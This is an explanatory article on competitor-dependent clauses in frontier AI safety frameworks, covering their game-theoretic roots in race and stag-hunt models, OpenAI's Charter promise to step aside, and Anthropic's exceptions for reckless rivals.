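# Competitor-Dependent Clauses in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks and Their Origins in Analyses of the AI Race

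## Why one developer's caution can depend on its rivals

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the makers of the Claude, Gemini and GPT models, have all published safety policies with competitor-dependent clauses. These clauses tie a developer's safeguards, delays or pauses to the conduct of its rivals. Some, called lowering clauses, permit weaker safeguards when a rival is less careful. Others, called raising clauses, require more care, or a delay, when rivals are careful or far behind. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research organisation GovAI, counted thirteen organisations with published policies. At least six of them compare the risk of their own models, openly or by implication, with that of their competitors' models.

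Game theorists have long studied how to act when caution is worthwhile only if others are cautious too. The reasons for writing such a clause and the reasons for worrying about one both come from this problem.

### What a safety framework commits a developer to

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. California's SB 53, a law enacted in September 2025, sets numerical thresholds. According to the law firm Orrick's guide to the act, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer is a company that builds such models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

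A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. By late 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced one, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an assessment by an international group of experts. Most of these policies focus on models that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on models that act on their own in harmful ways.

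The usual framework is built around an if-then commitment. If a model can do some dangerous thing, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, in some cases, training it further. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Suppose a model could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a better than one-in-ten chance of success. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no specialist training. The developer may release such a model only in a form that would reliably keep even a determined user from getting that advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so well that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them,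 because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals. A developer that cannot yet do both should not release the model or even store it. In practice, that probably means pausing further development once tests show that the model is close to having the ability.

A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers the commitment. A framework may have several for the same danger, as OpenAI's does. Its High threshold covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and its Critical threshold covers abilities that open unprecedented ones. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December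 2025). Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

The "if" condition is also no longer remote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced during 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold.

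Companies began writing frameworks voluntarily, and many of the measures in them remain voluntary. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists civil penalties for violations. But the law requires a developer only to describe how it approaches thresholds and safeguards, and leaves much of the substance to the company. A developer that invokes a competitor-dependent clause in its own framework would therefore seem to be complying with that framework. Developers can also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

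### Two developers, careful or in a rush

Safeguards take staff, money and time, and delay can put a developer behind its rivals. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described how this pressure spreads. If one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. If they all do so, they end up roughly where they started relative to one another, but with riskier systems. The argument relies on coming first being worth a good deal, and Askell and colleagues conceded that it may not be, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

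AI developers face a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of safety work, and the companies can still compete over everything else.

The problem has a harder and an easier version, and an example with two developers shows the difference. Each can rush or be careful, which means putting the promised safeguards in place even if that takes months. The table gives the payoff to one developer, and the rival faces the same numbers. The numbers are invented, and a higher one means an outcome the developer likes better.

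| The developer's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (both games) | 4 | 0 |
| Rush, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Rush, in the assurance game | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival is careful gets 5 by rushing and 4 by being careful. If the rival rushes, the developer gets 2 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Rushing is better either way, so two developers that look only to their own payoffs will both rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by being careful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out, a player needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that rushing is better. Trust does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still gains a point by rushing.

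The assurance game changes one payoff. A developer that rushes while its rival is careful now gets 3, less than the 4 it gets when both are careful. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Two hunters have agreed to hunt a stag, which neither can catch alone, and have lost sight of each other. Each would rather share the stag than eat a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other goes after a hare gets nothing. Neither hunter wants to break the agreement, but each fears that the other will.

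In this game the right choice depends on how likely the rival is to be careful. Call that probability p. A careful developer receives 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 4p. A developer that rushes receives 3 with probability p and 2 with probability 1 − p, which comes to 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Care is the better choice when

4p > p + 2, that is, 3p > 2, that is, p > 2/3.

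This figure is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of a rival's cooperation at which cooperating is worthwhile. At exactly 2/3, both choices have the same expected payoff. A developer that thinks its rival is 80 percent likely to be careful should be careful too, since it expects 3.2 from care and 2.8 from rushing. If it puts the probability at 50 percent, it expects 2 from care and 2.5 from rushing, so it should rush, even though both companies would prefer that neither did. The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives p > 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

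The threshold is 2/3 because, in the invented payoffs, a developer that is careful alone scores 2 points less than if it rushed alongside its rival, while one that rushes alone scores only 1 point less than if both were careful. Changing either gap moves the threshold. Askell and colleagues identified five factors that favour cooperation, and much of their effect comes from changing these gaps.

The evidence people usually cite does not settle whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported on a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies acknowledged that no single lab could realistically slow down alone. That is true in both games, since the payoff for being careful alone is 0 in each. The games differ in whether a company would still rush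 if it were sure that its rivals were being careful, and a petition for everyone to slow down together cannot show that. A large prize for coming first pushes the payoff for rushing alone up towards 5, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Liability, regulation, wary customers and a company's own dislike of causing harm push it down towards 3, as in a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues believed that many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society. They added that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt, because a player that cheats can expect retaliation in later rounds.

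Real races also have more than two entrants, which makes assurance harder to get. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 0.9 probability of being careful, and a single rusher is enough to spoil the benefit of care. The chance that all four are careful is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. This is just under 2/3, so on these numbers four quite trustworthy rivals would not be trustworthy enough. The example also simplifies in the developers' favor by treating care as all or nothing. In practice care comes in degrees, and outsiders may be unable to tell how much of it a rival is taking.

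### Three kinds of promise

If the difficulty is a lack of assurance, a published promise might supply some. Much depends on the form of the promise.

The simplest promise is unconditional, with a company committing to keep its safeguards whatever anyone else does. In the assurance game, this is enough if the rival believes it, because a rival that is sure the other company will be careful does best by being careful too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival does best by rushing, which gives it 5 and leaves the company that made the promise with 0. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, raised a practical version of this worry. A developer that holds to a fixed standard while others proceed with weaker safeguards could be at a disadvantage, and might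 be unable to maintain the standard without industry-wide or international rules.

A developer can promise to be careful if its rival is. If the rival believes the promise and each side can check what the other does, the rival can no longer rush while the developer stays careful. It must choose between care on both sides, worth 4, and a rush on both sides, worth 2, so it should choose care in either game. But the arrangement may never start. If two companies have each promised to be careful once the other is, each can wait indefinitely for the other to go first, and both can keep rushing without breaking their promises.

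A company can also make its safety commitments conditional on what its rivals do. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" stating that a developer may stop following them if a company that doesn't follow them is close to building more capable models. Karnofsky argued that rules binding only responsible developers could let irresponsible ones win the race.

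The conditional promise and the reserved right look similar on paper. Under either one, a company is careful if its rival is careful and free to rush if its rival rushes. Deleting the clause about rivals makes a framework stricter if the clause is a reserved right, because the safeguards then apply in every case, and looser if it is a conditional promise, because the company then has one fewer duty. Clauses that let a company lower its safeguards are therefore reserved rights, while a clause that raises them when rivals are careful is a conditional promise.

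The two kinds of commitment also have different effects when a company can't see what its rival is doing, which is often the case because companies keep many of their safeguards confidential. A company that has promised to be careful only if its rival is careful has no evidence that this condition is met, so it has no obligation and may rush. If it has instead reserved the right to stop being careful when its rival stops, it must stay careful until it has evidence that the rival has stopped. The reserved right therefore works better here, but only if the clause requires real proof rather than a suspicion about the rival's plans.

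With three or more developers, the comparison can reverse. Suppose A and B are careful, C rushes, and A has reserved the right to stop being careful if any other developer does. B must now expect less care from A, and if B's confidence in A falls below B's trust threshold, B will rush too. Williams and colleagues similarly warned that, under safety frameworks, a single defector could lead many companies to lower their safeguards at once. If A's promise had depended only on B's behaviour, C's rushing would not have released A from it.

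The reserved right also provides weak assurance because A can choose not to use it. If rivals expected A to match any rush, that might deter them, because it would cut the payoff for rushing from 3 or 5 to 2. But a clause that says only that A "may" do so gives them little reason to expect it, and it gives a careful rival no commitment beyond those A had already made.

Companies usually defend lowering clauses on other grounds, arguing that their own model would add little danger. This argument concerns marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what other available systems already pose, rather than absolute risk, which is the risk it poses regardless of other systems. A rival's unprotected model can reduce a developer's marginal risk almost to zero without changing its absolute risk, so a developer that judges itself by marginal risk may conclude that relaxing its safeguards does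 little harm. The Frontier Model Forum used the term "risk creep" for the danger in this reasoning, which is that many models that each add a little risk can together add a great deal.

A competitor-dependent clause can work as a promise that gives rivals the assurance they need to make their own caution worthwhile, or as an exemption that lets the company that wrote it match the least careful rival. Which role it plays depends on its wording, specifically what triggers the clause, what it then permits or requires, and who decides when it has been triggered.

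## What the analyses before 2023 said cooperation needed

Years before any developer published a safety framework, researchers at Oxford and OpenAI studied when competing developers would cut corners on safety and what might persuade them not to. OpenAI also promised to step aside for a careful rival. Together, these early texts set a fairly demanding standard for the clauses that followed.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

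*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first true AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The model assumes that finishing first is worth a great deal, and that the more the winning team has skimped on precautions, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

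Each team in the model has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so adding safety lowers a team's score as much as losing the same amount of capability. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

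The number µ sets how much skill matters. If µ is large, a weaker team usually can't close the gap in skill by dropping its precautions, but if µ is small, recklessness can easily decide the race.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

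Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They suggested that real teams might reach it by repeatedly reducing their safety a little in response to each other's reductions. They solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

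Suppose first that two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and that neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about half a point. But the cut also adds a 1 percent risk of disaster to the half of races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of a safe win by half a point. The team gains nothing overall, so both teams stay at total safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

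If each team knows its own capability, then in equilibrium each chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. Weaker teams choose less safety because they seldom win and so have little to lose by taking risks. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.1, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25 percent chance of disaster. The chance of disaster averages one in three over all possible pairs of teams.

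If both capabilities are public, the stronger team can see that its rival is only 0.4 behind. With an enmity of 1, the rival gets nothing from losing, so it would abandon all precautions if that were enough to win, which would bring its score to 1.1. The leader has to keep its score at 1.1 or above, so its safety can be at most 0.4. The same two teams now face a 60 percent chance of disaster, and the average over all pairs is 42 percent.

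The table applies the formulas from the paper to this case and to some variations on it.

| Chance of disaster | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
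| Two teams, enmity 0.2, µ = 0.5 | 0% | 72% | 35% |

The danger falls when skill matters more and when the teams are less hostile. Having fewer teams usually reduces it too. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, having more teams can be slightly safer, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is never more dangerous when no team knows any capabilities than when teams have that information, and in most cases it is safer. The last row of the table shows an exception to the rest of the pattern. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. Knowing a rival's capability is dangerous mainly when the race is close, and it helps when one team is far ahead. If the capabilities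 are 1.8 and 0.7, with an enmity of 1, a leader that can see the gap chooses total safety, while a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.9.

The model doesn't let teams make binding agreements, but its payoffs show which teams would want one. Suppose both teams could commit to total safety, again with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. A team that knows only its own capability, say 1, would double its expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.5. If the capabilities are public, at 1.5 and 1.1, the leader's payoff rises from 0.4 to 1, but the trailing team gets 0 either way and has no reason to agree. If enmity is 0.5 instead, the trailing team does have a reason, because its payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.5. So an agreement looks easiest to reach before anyone knows who is ahead, or between companies that would mind less if the other won.

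The model is more useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect than for its percentages, which are not forecasts. Real developers release one AI system after another instead of running a single race to a finish, and precautions do not always slow them down.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Armstrong and colleagues thought the best way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. OpenAI soon promised something similar in its Charter, a statement of principles that Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. This promise appears to be the first competitor-dependent one by an AI developer. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for precautions.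 If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This is a drastic raising clause, since a careful rival's lead would oblige OpenAI to give up the race. The 2013 model shows why such a promise could be valuable. In it, the leader with a capability of 1.5 cuts its safety to 0.4 only because the team behind might overtake it. If the trailing team will reliably drop out, the leader can choose total safety without that risk. The promise also gives the leader a reason to be careful, because OpenAI would not step aside for a careless leader.

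It would be hard to hold OpenAI to this clause, though. The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", or specify who would decide whether a rival qualified. The two-year condition is only an example of what the trigger "might be". OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, which it would have to negotiate with a competitor when both had the most at stake. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computers. The clause also does not clearly cover two projects that are equally close to AGI, and in the 2013 model a tie between known rivals is the worst case, in which they take no precautions. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, and if it did so, it would rarely be far enough behind a rival for the clause to apply.

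After Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI may also have needed Microsoft's consent to keep the promise in its Charter, though readers of the Charter could not see this. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a *New Yorker* investigation of OpenAI's internal documents. According to that summary, Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic, had pushed for the clause and made it his top safety demand in the Microsoft deal. The summary also said that, as the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger under the clause, from which Microsoft stood to lose as an investor.

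OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and its descriptions of it have softened. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described it as a clause about helping other organisations "to advance safety instead of racing with them", which sounds more like cooperating on research than leaving the race. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five new principles for the company, none of which was to step aside for a rival. The nearest thing to it is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026) compared the two documents for Euronews in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

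Formally, that was an overstatement, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026 with the clause intact. But earlier that month OpenAI (2026) had published a policy agenda that said the five new principles guide its work, and according to Tech Brew, insiders say the Charter no longer guides the company's behaviour. The company's view of competition also seems to have changed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on superintelligence but also wrote that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

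Altman had promised in April that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. The document containing that promise does not mention the clause, so a rival would have to guess whether OpenAI would still step aside.

### When it pays to trust a rival

A year after the Charter, Askell and colleagues cited the clause as an example of what companies could do to avoid a harmful race between close frontrunners. They were more interested in the general conditions under which a company should cooperate. Let a be a company's payoff when both companies are careful, b its payoff for being careful alone, c its payoff for rushing alone, and d its payoff when both rush. With p again standing for the probability that the rival will be careful, care is rational when

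pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

As long as a is greater than c, this rearranges to give the trust threshold:

p > (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)].

The assurance game described earlier had payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, which give a threshold of 2/3. Askell and colleagues drew five factors from the inequality, and OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, illustrated them with examples, several from other industries. The last column of the table shows how the 2/3 threshold changes when one payoff changes by one point.

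| Factor | What changes | Illustration | New trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies disclose how much they invest in safety | Still 2/3, but p is more likely to exceed it |
| Shared upside | a rises from 4 to 5 | Early safety norms prevent accidents and misuse | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | b rises from 0 to 1 | Electronics makers must use lead-free solder to sell in the EU, so they lose little if another firm ignores the rule | 1/2 |
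| Low advantage | c falls from 3 to 2 | A maker of non-standard USB connectors gains little, because they fit few devices | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | d falls from 2 to 1 | The Three Mile Island accident led the nuclear industry to fund its own inspectors | 1/2 |

Trust alone cannot solve the prisoner's dilemma, so somebody first has to lower the payoff for rushing alone. Cutting it by two points, from 5 to 3, turns the dilemma into the assurance game. A one-point cut would not be enough, because a company certain that its rival would be careful would then be indifferent between rushing and being careful.

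The best early argument for lowering clauses is based on exposure. A company that can drop its safeguards when a rival drops theirs has less to lose by being careful at first. If the clause raises b from 0 to 1, the company needs only a 50 percent chance that its rival will be careful, instead of 67 percent. The clause could therefore help cooperation to start. But the rival is making the same calculation, and it may think a company with such a clause is less likely to be careful. Whether the clause helps overall depends on which effect is larger, which depends on how easily the company can invoke it.

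Companies can also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Askell and colleagues pointed out that a company that underestimates the risks will see less harm in rushing. More cautious companies then trust it less and worry more about what will happen if it gets ahead, so cooperation can fail even when both sides act in good faith.

When one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and visible distrust spreads in the same way. Suppose A and B play the assurance game round after round, and each has promised to do whatever the other did last time. Both are careful until A mistakes a late safety report for a broken promise and rushes in the next round. In the round after that, B copies A and rushes, while A copies B's last move and is careful again. From then on they take turns rushing. Each company gets 3 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 1.5,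 which is worse than the 2 that each would get if both rushed every time. Askell and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, recommended a degree of forgiveness because a company that overlooks an isolated lapse can prevent this cycle or end it.

Askell and colleagues proposed four strategies for raising trust and improving the payoffs. The first is to correct false beliefs about AI development, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do, and to make it widely known that others share the same concerns. The second is joint research, within the limits of antitrust law, on safety benchmarks, shared datasets and ways to prove that a system will behave as intended, among other topics. The third is for companies to open more of their work to outside scrutiny, for instance by explaining their release decisions, admitting visitors to their laboratories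 or paying outsiders to find flaws. The fourth is for companies, governments and customers to penalise low standards and reward high ones, for example with early access to the newest computing hardware.

Askell and colleagues' examples from other industries suggest that voluntary standards work better when a regulator backs them. The American nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They thought this might be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions.

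The paper acknowledges that its analysis treats care as all or nothing and assumes that companies decide whether to cooperate, although a company may neglect safety without realising it. The analysis also assumes that each company understands perfectly what the other is doing and saying. In practice, an agreement may be too vague for anyone to tell when a company has broken it, so the other companies would not know when to respond. The paper also notes that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played only once. That would weaken any promise that depends on retaliation or forgiveness in later rounds.

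### Claims that outsiders can check

A company's promise raises its rival's estimate of p only if the rival believes the promise. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* how AI developers could make their safety claims easier to check. One of their starting questions was how a developer could verify that its competitors would follow good practice and not cut corners to gain an advantage.

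They used "verifiable claim" to mean a statement precise enough for people to use evidence and argument to judge whether it is true. "We take safety seriously" is hardly precise enough, but a company could claim that "an outside team tests every model for help with biological weapons before we release it", which would qualify if someone other than the company could find out whether the tests took place.

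"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed ten ways to produce evidence that outsiders can use to check AI developers' claims. The institutional proposals include independent audits, exercises in which people try to make a system misbehave, bounties for finding bias or safety flaws, and sharing incident reports. The software proposals include records that let an investigator reconstruct how a company built and used a system. The hardware proposals include secure chips and precise measurement of how much computing power a project uses. The paper also called for more computing power for academics, who otherwise cannot run the large experiments needed to test big companies' claims.

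Audits are probably the most useful of these for a competitor-dependent clause. An auditor can look at confidential material and publish only a conclusion, so a company can reassure its rivals without giving them its secrets. But an auditor that depends on the developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. An audit also describes what a company did up to the inspection, whereas a conditional promise concerns what the company will do later, perhaps under much greater pressure. It is even harder to prove that a company has paused training altogether, as the offers of 2026 would require.

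### A rival's abilities and a rival's safeguards

Armstrong and colleagues warned that information could make a race more dangerous, and six years later Askell and colleagues asked developers for more openness. The two papers are mostly about different information, so they conflict less than they seem to. The teams in the 2013 model learn about capabilities. They never observe each other's precautions and don't need to, because in equilibrium every team correctly predicts how careful the others will be. Askell and colleagues wanted developers to trust that their rivals are taking precautions. The 2013 finding about information on capabilities is therefore not evidence that information about precautions is harmful.

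Evidence about safeguards can still have mixed effects. In the assurance game, a company that thinks its rival is 50 percent likely to be careful will rush if it has no further evidence. If it could see what its rival was doing, it would be careful half the time, so openness helps. A company that starts at 70 percent is careful without any evidence, but if it could look, it would find its rival rushing 30 percent of the time and start rushing too. Openness therefore helps most when companies wrongly distrust each other, and it can do harm when they wrongly trust each other. Openness also has a benefit that this example leaves out, since a company has a reason to improve its safeguards once it knows its rival can see them.

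In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate. Under many safety frameworks, a company that announces stronger safeguards also reveals that its model has, or may have, reached a capability threshold. Measurements of computing power would give rivals a rough idea of how capable the next model will be. Some competitor-dependent clauses also need capability information to work. OpenAI could not have applied its Charter clause without estimating how close a rival was to AGI. The 2013 model suggests that companies in a close race are better off without that information.

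Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. Askell and colleagues favoured opening up in stages, so that no company has to risk much at once, but stopping short of full transparency, because some information helps people misuse AI systems. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to publish detailed evidence about safeguards and leave the finer measurements of capability to an auditor, who could report only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold.

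### What a conditional promise would need

None of these analyses lists requirements for a conditional promise, but their arguments imply at least five, and OpenAI's Charter clause does not fully meet any of them.

The promise needs a trigger that both companies would recognise when it occurred. Otherwise they can honestly disagree about whether one of them has broken the promise, and that disagreement can start a spiral of distrust. "Safety-conscious" is too vague for this. A much clearer condition would be that a rival has released a model with a particular dangerous ability and has not let outsiders test its safeguards.

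It also needs evidence that can be checked by someone other than the company making the promise. The evidence must cover both the rival's conduct, which triggers the clause, and the company's own, because a rival that cannot see whether the company is keeping its promise has little reason to raise its estimate of p.

The company may also be unable to tell whether the trigger has occurred. The most reassuring default, as with a reserved right, is to stay careful until there is good evidence against the rival. If the promise doesn't cover this case, the rival must allow for the possibility that the company might abandon its caution over a rumour.

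A company's response to its competitors should be limited. Armstrong and colleagues described a ratchet in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others, possibly until the danger is very high. Suppose that A cuts its safety work by 10 points and that each company then responds to the other's latest cut with one half as large. B cuts 5 points, A cuts another 2.5, and the cuts shrink toward zero, leaving A down about 13 points and B about 7. If each company instead matches every cut and adds a point to get ahead, the process stops only when there is nothing left to cut. An excessive response is also a problem in raising clauses. The Charter would have OpenAI stop competing altogether, and a company facing so large a sacrifice has a strong motive to decide that the condition has not been met.

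Last, the companies need a way to return to cooperation. A lowering clause could state what evidence from the rival would restore the original safeguards, or it could let the weaker safeguards expire after a few months unless the company publicly justified keeping them. Raising clauses also need a way to be reversed, because a rival that was careful when it took the lead may not stay careful. The Charter has no provision for a project that becomes reckless after OpenAI has stopped competing with it.

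## Anthropic's exceptions for reckless rivals, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic has included an exception for reckless rivals in its Responsible Scaling Policy since the first version, which was also the first frontier safety framework. In 2023 the exception covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state on course to cause a global catastrophe. A year later Anthropic replaced it with a footnote that any careless AI developer could trigger.

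### A promise to pause, except in an emergency

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, then its latest model, at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own. Each level required tighter security and stronger protection against misuse than the one below.

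Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more capable models than it could safeguard. It would test for the next capability level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It designed the tests to give a warning while effective compute was still roughly sixfold below the danger point. If a model reached the next level during training anyway, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and its executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

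The exception appears in the rules for amending the policy. In an extreme emergency, Anthropic "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. AI also had to be useful in defending against the threat. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with government authorities and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

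This is a lowering clause, but a rival company that skimped on testing would be a far less serious threat than the rogue state in the example. The wording leaves gaps, because the rogue state is only an example and Anthropic could have recognised other emergencies, and because a company that consults a government can still ignore its advice. But the justification is narrow. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions because its AI could help stop the catastrophe, and the existence of someone else's dangerous model would not be enough.

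Anthropic ruled out that weaker justification in a footnote elsewhere in the document. A model could drop to a lower safety level if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find. But to avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic would not count information that became available through other companies' language models. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic therefore measured Claude's risk against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems, so a rival's carelessness could not make a Claude model count as safer.

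### The case for conditional pauses

Anthropic had worked closely with ARC Evals, now called METR, and credited it with developing the framework. A week after Anthropic's policy took effect, METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which acknowledged that such policies could even increase risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved as fast as they could. METR suggested that developers could guard against this by writing some flexibility into their policies.

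METR's version of the exception allows a developer to keep scaling only if it believes that the risks from others' scaling are unacceptably high and has exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer must tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe. It must also keep working with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, including itself.

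The admission is probably the most effective of these conditions. A company that has to describe its own product as an immediate catastrophic danger risks losing customers and staff and prompting regulators to intervene, so it is unlikely to invoke the clause for a small commercial advantage. Governments would also get a clear warning from a company that has strong incentives not to give one.

Some campaigners in 2023 wanted AI developers to stop scaling at once, without waiting for tests to show danger. METR thought a conditional rule could appeal both to them and to people who believed it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would continue until dangerous abilities appeared, then halt. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay from the same debate, faulted pause advocates for having no coherent policy position. It presented "evaluation-gated scaling" as a concrete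 proposal and a necessary first step. Under this approach, test results determine whether a company may train a more capable model.

Karnofsky made a political argument for the same approach in his essay *We're Not Ready*, which a commenter quoted under his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected a much broader consensus for pausing under certain conditions than for pausing immediately, and thought this consensus would make good regulation easier to achieve. A company's voluntary promise was thus a step towards a law that would also bind its rivals. On this view, an escape clause makes sense because it frees the company from holding out alone indefinitely if no such law passes.

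The escape clause that Karnofsky suggested in 2024 is much easier to trigger than METR's, although he referred readers to METR for more detailed wording. His clause depends only on whether a company outside the commitments is about to take the lead. It doesn't require the rival's model to be dangerous or the developer to have tried anything else first.

In October 2023 METR edited its page on these policies after some readers objected that it might seem to present voluntary policies as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, reliable worldwide pause. In the edited version, METR describes the policies as a first step and predicts that voluntary commitments will not be enough to contain the risks.

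*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper published by GovAI, considered a different response to a rival's dangerous model. It examined how developers could pause together if one of them discovered that a model had sufficiently dangerous capabilities. One company's discovery would then make the others more careful, whereas an escape clause may make them less careful if the company with the dangerous model fails to protect it.

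### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework and to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also agreed that, in the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

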